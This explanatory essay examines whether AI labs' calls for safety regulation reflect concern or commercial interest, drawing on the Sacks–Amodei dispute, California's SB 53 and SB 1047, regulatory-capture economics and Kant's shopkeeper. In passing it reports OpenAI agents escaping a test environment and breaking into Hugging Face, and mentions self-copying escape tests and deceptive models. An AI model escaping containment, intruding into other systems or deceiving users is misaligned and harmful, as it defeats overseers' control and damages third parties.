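# Mixed motives and the moral worth of AI safety advocacy that also serves commercial interest

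## Why are AI labs' motives for seeking regulation in doubt?

AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Their leaders have warned for years that these models could cause great harm, and have asked governments to regulate them. The rules they ask for could also make the labs money, because smaller rivals may be unable to afford compliance. The warnings could help sales too, since a lab that warns of danger may look like the responsible one to buy from. The dispute over the labs' motives draws on philosophical work on mixed motives that long predates the labs, and on economists' studies of firms that profit from their own regulation.

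In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that he had heard from people he trusted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, co-hosts the podcast. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks then repeated an older charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, eliminating competition from startups and from open-source models, which anyone may download and run. Sacks later added that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and that its queues would put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

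Amodei replied to Baker on X on 15 August (the date is from Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*), and his reply also addressed Sacks's charge. He called it "a false choice" that AI must be either concentrated through regulation or distributed widely, and wrote that the result depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors, for instance by exempting small companies.

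Both sides had made these arguments before. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested at a summit in Paris that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October Sacks, still in government, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported the remark the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Within a week, Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had taken Anthropic's side and Amodei had published a rebuttal, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In the rebuttal, Amodei argued that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us."

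### What the labs have asked for

Such requests go back at least to the months around the release of GPT-4, when Anthropic was a much smaller business than it is now. The research group AI Impacts (2023) collected the early statements. In February 2023 OpenAI called for independent audits before new systems are released, and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that if he could make the rules, he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would also set safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and require audits by outside experts.

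OpenAI published a statement on "superintelligence" in the same month, proposing an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and raising the possibility of a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability. But at the Senate hearing, Altman opposed an immediate six-month pause. He wanted audits and safety standards and "not a calendar clock pause". In June, OpenAI told a US government agency that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, which would not have covered the products it was then selling. OpenAI may have wanted to protect those products, or it may have thought the danger lay in the stronger models still to come. The text of the request fits both readings, and much of the later record is similarly ambiguous.

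Anthropic moved more slowly. Amodei also testified to the Senate in 2023, but his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company feared laws written too early would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. It settled on transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and supported state laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois. The essay goes much further, proposing that an outside body test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and that the government be able to block a model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* immediately predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic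 of locking in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

By July the heads of three rival labs had published proposals within five weeks of one another, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and all wanted the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei asked for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block releases from the start. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman again used the IAEA as a model, this time for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

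The same article gives the most concrete ground for suspicion, which is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process requires, while most startups do not. It also mentions that Washington had intervened twice that summer, without any settled procedure, to restrict or delay access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab in that position might want a regulator because a predictable one is better for business than an unpredictable one, a motive that is neither public-spirited nor aimed at competitors.

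The labs as a group also haven't always asked for more regulation. Amodei wrote in an August post that six months earlier, most of the industry was still pushing for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws, with no apparent federal scheme to replace them.

The requests of late 2026 concern speed. An open letter whose signatories included Amodei asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Willison (2026) noted in early August. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Its three proposals appear in 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic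 CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese news report:

- outside evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to a lab's systems;
- legal support for labs in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards without breaking antitrust law;
- coordination on pace worldwide.

Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that he and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, backed the call that day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

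In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the call into principles for legislation. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and sets out voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards the same principles.

One possible explanation for the timing is that in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Amodei's September essay treats as a warning to every lab. Another is commercial. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently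 winning the race. The antitrust proposal can also be read either way, because rivals would need permission to agree on a slower pace whether they wanted to prevent a disaster or to form a cartel.

### Motives, credit and capture

Arguments about all this use a handful of terms loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

A *motive* is a consideration that moves someone to act, as opposed to an effect they merely foresee. A woman who cycles to work to keep fit knows that she will sometimes arrive wet, but she does not cycle in order to get wet. Similarly, a lab can know that a testing rule will hurt its rivals and still ask for the rule for other reasons. So even if Anthropic would gain from a rule and Amodei knows it, that is not enough to show that he asks for the rule because of the gain.

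People often act from several motives at once. When some of these are morally better than others, the person has *mixed motives*. For example, a man might clear the snow from his elderly neighbour's path because he worries she'll fall, and also because he wants to borrow her garage.

An action is *overdetermined* when each of two or more motives would have been enough alone. For example, a driver stops at a red light with children on the crossing and a police car behind him. Either the children or the police would have been enough to make him stop. The man with the shovel may be different. Perhaps he would have stayed indoors without the thought of the garage, in which case his concern for his neighbour was real but too weak to get him out of the house. A passer-by could not tell whether that concern would have been enough alone, and the same difficulty arises with a lab that has both a safety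 reason and a business reason for what it says.

*Moral worth* is the credit someone deserves for a right action because of why they did it. An action can be right and still have no moral worth. For example, two people might each hand in a wallet they found, one out of concern for the owner and the other because they had noticed a security camera. Both did the right thing, with the same result, but most people would praise only the first.

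*Regulatory capture* happens when regulation comes to serve the industry it should restrain, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Suppose a town creates a board to keep hair salons clean. Established hairdressers fill its seats and require two years of training to open a salon. The salons are no cleaner, and haircuts cost more. This is capture because of whom the rules serve, even though the hairdressers may sincerely believe the training is necessary. When Sacks speaks of a capture *strategy*, he adds a claim about purpose. He could be right about the outcome and wrong about the purpose, or the reverse, since a lab might seek capture and fail to get it.

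### Three questions in one accusation

People use "They only want it for the money" to make at least three objections to a lab's call for regulation, and different facts settle each one. The first is that the lab deserves no credit for speaking up, which depends on why the lab spoke up. The second is that nobody should believe what the lab says about the danger, which depends on whether the lab would have said it even if it were false. The third is that the rule the lab wants is a bad one, which depends on what the rule does once it is in force.

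A hypothetical lab, Tarn, has directors who care only about profit. Tarn announces that its newest model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and it publishes the tests. It then asks for a law requiring every company that trains a language model, however small, to pay for a six-month outside examination. Unlike most of its competitors, Tarn can afford this. The directors deserve no moral credit, because the danger to the public played no part in their decision. Their warning is still fairly believable, because rivals have every reason to repeat the tests and expose an exaggeration, and the directors, knowing this, checked the figures first. The law is a poor one because it would close a two-person firm whose translation model could never help anybody make a virus.

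If Tarn's directors were instead people who lie awake worrying about the virus, they would earn some credit, but the law they propose would be just as bad. If the directors were still greedy but the legislature confined the law to models as capable as Tarn's own, the law would be better and the directors no more admirable. If Tarn instead kept its tests secret, the danger might be just as real, but outsiders would have only the word of a company that stands to gain.

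People in the actual debate switch between these questions, often without saying so. The charge of "fear-mongering" is a reason not to believe Anthropic, while "a DMV for AI" is a complaint about a rule and would be just as strong if Amodei's motives were pure. Amodei's remark about startups as customers is about motive, and his remark about exempting small companies is about what the rules would do.

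Some critics separate the labs' motives from the question of how AI should be regulated. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to entrusting him with so much power. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. On the other side, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* explicitly sets aside Amodei's motivations and argues that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing. Kahn also focuses on effects, but defends regulation, arguing that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Whether that comparison applies to AI depends on how much the testing costs, not on anyone's motives.

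People understandably treat the questions as one, because few legislators can judge a test for biological-weapons risk themselves. They go by whom they trust, and trust depends partly on motives. But everyone in the argument has motives to examine. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out, and Baker is an investor too. Strict rules might cost investors like them money, just as they might make money for Anthropic.

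## How can a safety rule benefit the lab that asks for it?

Economists have argued for more than fifty years that a rule can make some of the companies it covers richer, even though companies usually complain about regulation. Older work on oil quotas, trucking and Sunday drinking laws already describes most of what people now suspect AI labs of doing.

### Why a company might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the US government's limits on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion a year or more. He argued that the powerful oil industry preferred these limits to cash because cash attracts new companies, which then take a share of it, while a limit on competition keeps the money with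 existing companies. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter.

Industries also use the law against substitutes. Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states had looser truck weight limits where railway hauls were long, because trucks were little threat to long-distance rail. The limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good, so the railways were not the only influence.

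Stigler probably claimed too much. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses. He noticed that small companies often do better in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8%. People now treat the article as the origin of the idea that regulators can be captured, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

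Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains when a company profits from a cost it also bears. Making rivals' business more expensive can be profitable immediately, because the rivals cut production or raise their prices, whereas selling below cost to bankrupt them loses money at once that the company may never recover. In the model, a dominant company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit the dominant company sells and $3 to the cost of each unit its rivals sell, and the price rises by $2. If the dominant company sells as much as before, it makes $1 more per unit. If the price rose by only 50 cents, it would make 50 cents less per unit.

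In the same year Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why costly rules attract unlikely supporters. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that company representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of expensive rules. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because bars compete with them. Politicians can please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "crude", but economists and lawyers had by then applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

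The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere, but argues that the resulting rules would still burden small companies most. The labs don't fit the theory perfectly, because Amodei both makes the moral case and sells the product, while Yandle's bootleggers left the moral case to the Baptists.

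### A rule that costs $10 million

Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on outside tests and compliance staff. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $100 million. Two companies of the smaller size, whose profit margins were below 10%, now lose money and close. The large company picks up half of their combined $200 million in sales and, at a 20% profit margin, earns an extra $20 million. After paying for its own compliance, it is $10 million better off. It would break even if it won only a quarter of the lost sales.

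If the rule instead exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the two small companies stay open and keep their customers, and the large company loses $10 million a year.

Even without the exemption, the large company's gain is tiny, at 0.02% of its revenue. The labs' serious competitors are mostly one another, and a flat fee gives a lab no advantage over a competitor of the same size. The gain would matter more if one of the small companies would otherwise have grown into a serious rival, as JD Vance worried in Paris. An exemption helps such a company only until its revenue passes $500 million. The rule then costs it 2% of revenue, a hundred times the large company's share.

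Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two real examples of this from the economist Sam Peltzman, who defends a milder version of Stigler's theory. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule may be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition.

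Vague rules can have the same effect as expensive ones, because companies have to work out what they mean. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* makes this complaint about a European plan to let companies use sensitive data for AI if they have "appropriate" safeguards. Small companies would struggle to document what counts as appropriate, while dominant ones could go ahead.

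### Whom the California bills cover

In his August 2026 reply to Gavin Baker, Amodei cited two California bills as evidence that Anthropic's proposals spare smaller competitors. He wrote that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and the earlier SB 1047, about which it was "ambivalent", completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He said the threshold was $500 million for SB 53 and lower for SB 1047, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower figure.

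SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a threshold for the cost of training a model but none for revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

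| | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million to train the model |
| Main duties above both thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Write a safety protocol before training; be able to shut the model down; pay for a yearly outside audit |
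| Duties above the computing threshold only | Publish a short report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents | None, unless the company spends over $10 million adapting a model the bill already covers |

Amodei's "completely" is too strong for SB 53. A frontier developer with little revenue still has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But most of this takes little more than a web page. The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies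 fall under the law. A startup that trains modest models, like the two-person translation firm in the Tarn example, has no obligations under it.

SB 1047 is a weaker example for Amodei. A startup with no revenue that had raised $120 million and spent it on one very large training run would have needed the shutdown system, protocol and yearly audit the bill required. If these had cost $10 million a year, they would have taken up a noticeable share of its budget. Amodei also compares a company's yearly revenue with the price of training a single model as if they measured the same thing. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have been strange if they had expected it to protect them from startups.

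So his claim about small companies mostly holds for these two texts, though it may not always. By January 2027, and every year after, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains. The legislature also wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need separate rules. A large lab that wanted to burden startups could wait and lobby for lower thresholds.

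The other half of Amodei's claim, that the rules burden the frontier labs, looks weaker. SB 53 requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so a lab doesn't have to report on a strong model that it builds with less computation. Above that threshold, a large lab mostly has to publish and follow a safety framework it writes itself, whereas SB 1047 would have made it pay for a yearly outside audit.

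Amodei's newer proposals are harder to check because they are less specific. He says the government testing that Anthropic wants would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. He also says the letter on pacing AI development would slow the best models while others catch up, or at least that Anthropic would prefer to carry it out that way. Such a limit would hold back the leading lab, but it would also make it harder for a rival at the same level to overtake it.

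### Gains that survive an exemption

A safety rule that exempts small companies can still give one large lab an advantage over another. Suppose one lab already runs certain safety tests and another, equally rich, doesn't. A law requiring those tests would cost the first lab almost nothing, while the second would have to hire people and perhaps delay a release. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei, Ezell and colleagues for their study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The staffer thought large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while forcing "competitors . . . to be operating at that level."

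SB 53 partly fits this pattern. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the reporting duty through a system card, the document that labs often publish with a new model to describe its abilities and test results. Labs that already published frameworks and system cards therefore had less to change. But the legislature also gave a public-interest reason for the law, which was that not every developer reported consistently. And a lab that could once drop its framework at will now faces a fine for failing to follow it, although $1 million is very little to a company that takes in tens of billions.

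A lab may also want such a law for a more innocent reason. If careful testing is expensive, a lab that does it is at a disadvantage against labs that don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. From outside, wanting the rule for this reason looks the same as wanting it to raise rivals' costs. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the tests are worth doing.

Labs can also gain from preemption. If a mild federal law replaces several strict state ones, every lab saves on compliance costs, so the sponsor gains no edge over its rivals. The people whom the stricter laws would have protected lose out. On a smaller scale, SB 53 overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also includes a condition that limits this kind of harm: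 a developer may follow a designated federal rule on reporting incidents in place of California's only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Open-weight models play the role of margarine in Stigler's example. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run it without paying the labs that sell access to their own. The R Street Institute, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, thinks this general kind of competition is probably the labs' main reason to seek capture. A rule can hurt open-weight developers without mentioning them. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a lab that keeps its model on its own servers could comply quickly, but a company that had published its weights could not comply at all, because the copies are on other people's computers.

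SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the copies they control. It also required them to plan for the risk that others would modify a model dangerously, which is much harder for a company that has released its weights and cannot take them back. Whether that is unfair to open-weight developers depends on how dangerous the modified models would be. In the August post, Amodei supported testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, and said the rules he wants would leave room for them.

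A lab can gain from asking for a rule even if no legislature passes it. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a good reputation helps companies compete. A bank choosing an AI model may prefer the company that talks about testing, and a researcher frightened of AI may refuse to work anywhere else. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies get involved in policy partly "to look good". Another said that a large company may support regulation when its competitors are doing something unpopular, for instance with customers' private data. These gains don't harm the rule, and the lab would still get them if startups were exempt.

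Some critics say that a lab's safety warnings are themselves advertising. If a lab announces that its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a drug company might conclude that the model must be very good at biology, and investors might conclude that the lab is ahead. This can happen even if the lab doesn't exaggerate, because a more powerful model is often both more dangerous and more useful.

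Some warnings would not help a lab sell its product, though. A company that wants software to run its accounts will not be reassured to hear that the software may deceive its users or break out of a test environment. And if a lab calls its own product dangerous, anyone who later sues it can quote the warning. The advertising theory explains warnings about skill better than warnings about loss of control, and the labs give both.

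### Capture by weak rules

Sacks's charge is about strict rules that shut out competitors, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about the opposite. The researchers held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and the researchers contacted nobody then employed by a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked what regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it, and how companies tried to get it. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about.

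Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak regulation or none, for example through exemptions for particular companies or by letting the industry regulate itself. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it mattered. One said AI developers were not trying to protect their products because they had not yet made a commercial success of them. The other said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. When asked how companies influence policy, interviewees mentioned setting the agenda in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

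These opinions are nearly three years old and come from a small group that the researchers found partly through people they knew. The remark about commercial success is less convincing now, given how much Anthropic sells. The remark about billion-dollar training runs holds up better, since a company that can pay for one will not give up because of a $10 million compliance bill.

The interviews also suggest that exemptions don't always protect against regulatory capture. Two experts separately brought up Mistral, a French AI startup. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had helped found Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Rules that burden a small company can benefit Google, but exempting the company can also benefit its investors.

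In a later and larger count, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looked for 27 known patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases. Journalists therefore describe such conduct often, but the count doesn't measure how often the conduct changed a rule.

Yew and Judge argue that safety work itself can keep regulation away. They take the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. One of their examples is end-to-end encryption, which protects users' privacy, as companies say, but also saves those companies the cost of dealing with government demands for messages they cannot read. Testing AI models for danger can work similarly. If the labs run the best tests, legislators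 come to rely on the labs' expertise and may accept voluntary promises instead of passing a law. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were still "nascent" and that government should help them to mature. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic used the same idea to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge add another way that companies can benefit from safety advocacy, one that needs no new rule and would be lost if a strict one passed. They do not say that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying about their purpose. Tests for AI risk were immature in 2024, so the argument for waiting may have been correct as well as convenient for the companies.

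Labs could also benefit from a rule that applies to someone else. One of the experts in the interviews worried that governments would shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a lab builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Weak rules on the specialist alone can make the product less safe. Suitable rules on both act as a commitment and make the product safer and better than it would be with no rules. If the mathematical model is right, a lab that asks for duties only on its customers is asking for a worse law than a lab that accepts duties of its own.

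In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, Metcalf (2025) returns to the older worry that powerful organizations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this, because the subject is highly technical and a handful of companies hold most of the power, and that too few people have said so. Captured rules could protect those companies and block smaller developers, and Metcalf finds the existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. The argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a particular law, such as SB 53, is an example of capture. Judging that requires examining the thresholds and duties in the law's text.

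If asking for either strict or weak rules can be regulatory capture, a determined critic can find capture in anything a lab says to a legislator. The accusation is useful only when the critic explains who would gain and who would lose under the rule.

### Accusing others of capture

Companies that oppose a rule can also profit from accusing its supporters of self-interest. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who make this accusation. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In 2023 the firm said it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. According to one interviewee, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

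In what some people call *reverse regulatory capture*, a company that would have to pay to comply with a rule tells legislators that the rule is a plot by its competitors. The legislators, who distrust large companies, drop the rule, and the company avoids the expense. If the public loses as a result, this is ordinary regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because a company has influenced policy against the public interest.

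People who worry sincerely about capture also disagree about what to do. The R Street Institute would leave more of the oversight to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standards groups. But the labs can influence a voluntary group at least as easily as a government agency. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that industry had already set, or helped to set, many of the standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rely on long-standing general law, such as fraud and negligence law, because laws written for one technology tend to protect the companies that dominate it. This guards against capture better, because the labs would have no new rule to shape. But people mostly sue after the harm has happened, so lawsuits would do little to prevent the disasters that the labs warn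 about.

In the $10 million example, the large company loses money every year if the law exempts small firms. Persuading legislators that the law would crush startups would therefore be worth up to $10 million a year to the company, even though startups would pay nothing.

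## What does Kant's shopkeeper show about self-interested advocacy?

An AI lab can profit from a good rule as well as from a bad one, and people who like the rule may still give the lab no credit for requesting it. Philosophers usually discuss such cases through an example from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which a shopkeeper does the right thing because it is good for trade.

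### The fair price

Kant's shopkeeper could easily overcharge customers who don't know what things ought to cost, but he doesn't. Where there is plenty of trade, Kant says, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. This is not enough to make us believe that he acts from principles of honesty, because his own advantage required the fair price. Nor should we assume that he loves his customers too much to favour one over another. Kant concludes that he acts only out of self-interest.

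An action is *in conformity with duty* if it is what morality requires, whatever the reason for it. Someone acts *from duty* if they do it because morality requires it. When the shopkeeper charges a fair price, his action conforms to duty but isn't done from duty, so it has no moral worth.

Kant doesn't say the shopkeeper does anything wrong, and he sets wrong actions aside just before introducing the example. *Duty and Moral Worth* (McCarty, 2015) attributes much of the controversy to the assumption that Kant wants everything we do to have moral worth. In McCarty's view, Kant expects people to do their duty, and any further credit for their motive is a "moral ornament".

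Kant says that someone whose love of honour happens to lead them to serve the public deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Velleman's *Reading Kant's Groundwork* compares esteem to the way parents value each of their children as special, without ranking them. A lab director who campaigns for good safety rules to be remembered as the responsible one would deserve praise and encouragement.

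Kant says that the anxious care most people take of their own lives conforms to duty but has no moral worth, since they want to live anyway. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The people who run the labs would die in such a catastrophe along with everyone else. A director who wants strict rules because he is afraid for his own life is both sincere about the danger and self-interested, though people arguing about the labs tend to assume that he must be one or the other.

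### When honesty stops paying

The shopkeeper's motive matters to Kant because it is unreliable. If someone does the right thing for a reason other than morality, Kant calls the match between the action and the moral law "contingent and precarious". *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* quotes the philosopher Barbara Herman, who describes it as a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". Her point applies to kindness as well as greed, because someone who simply loves helping people might help a thief.

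Suppose overcharging a customer would bring the shopkeeper an extra $2, with a 1 in 100 chance that someone notices and the scandal costs him $500 in lost trade. Overcharging would cost him $5 on average, more than the $2 it brings in, so he stays honest. He then moves to a ferry port, where few customers ever return and a scandal would cost him only $50. The average cost falls to 50 cents, and he starts to cheat, though his motive hasn't changed. A shopkeeper who charged the fair price from duty would charge it in both places.

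A lab that supports safety rules only because they pay is in the same position as Kant's shopkeeper. The greedy directors of Tarn, the imaginary lab with the virus-designing model, would support six-month outside examinations until an examination delayed one of their own profitable releases. An observer who saw only the years before that release could not tell them from directors who cared about safety.

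Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said at Stanford in May 2026 that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Her remark describes an effect of safety, so it doesn't show that she shares the motive of Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because honesty is good for business. A shopkeeper who is honest on principle can also notice that honesty brings in customers. In the same talk she admitted that safety and speed can conflict. Anthropic had recently delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns, and she said it was uncomfortable to tell customers to wait. Her brother Dario had said in February that the company's safety work made its commercial pressure "even harder" (Fortune, 2026). They could both be right, since safety might win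 customers over several years and still lose sales this month. The shopkeeper comparison is about what a lab does when safety loses money overall.

Anthropic has accepted some losses of this kind, or at least the risk of them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash" and that it expects to keep speaking out. Nolan describes a larger loss. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A shopkeeper who cared only about trade would probably have kept the customer, unless he expected other customers to reward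 him for refusing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus less favourably. He thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Does a lab have a duty to lobby?

Anthropic's condition that the rest of the industry slow down too is one place where the comparison with the shopkeeper fails. An honest shopkeeper treats his own customers fairly even if every other shop in town cheats, but a lab that slows down alone may not make the public any safer. A lab could therefore refuse to slow down alone whether it cared a great deal about safety or only about its market share.

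A bigger difference is that the shopkeeper clearly owes his customers a fair price, while people disagree about whether a lab has any duty to lobby for regulation. It is hard to deny that a lab should tell the truth about the dangers of its own products. Some people would say it should also ask for rules, because it knows more about the dangers than legislators do. Others would say it should only answer legislators' questions, because companies with billions of dollars already have too much influence over the law.

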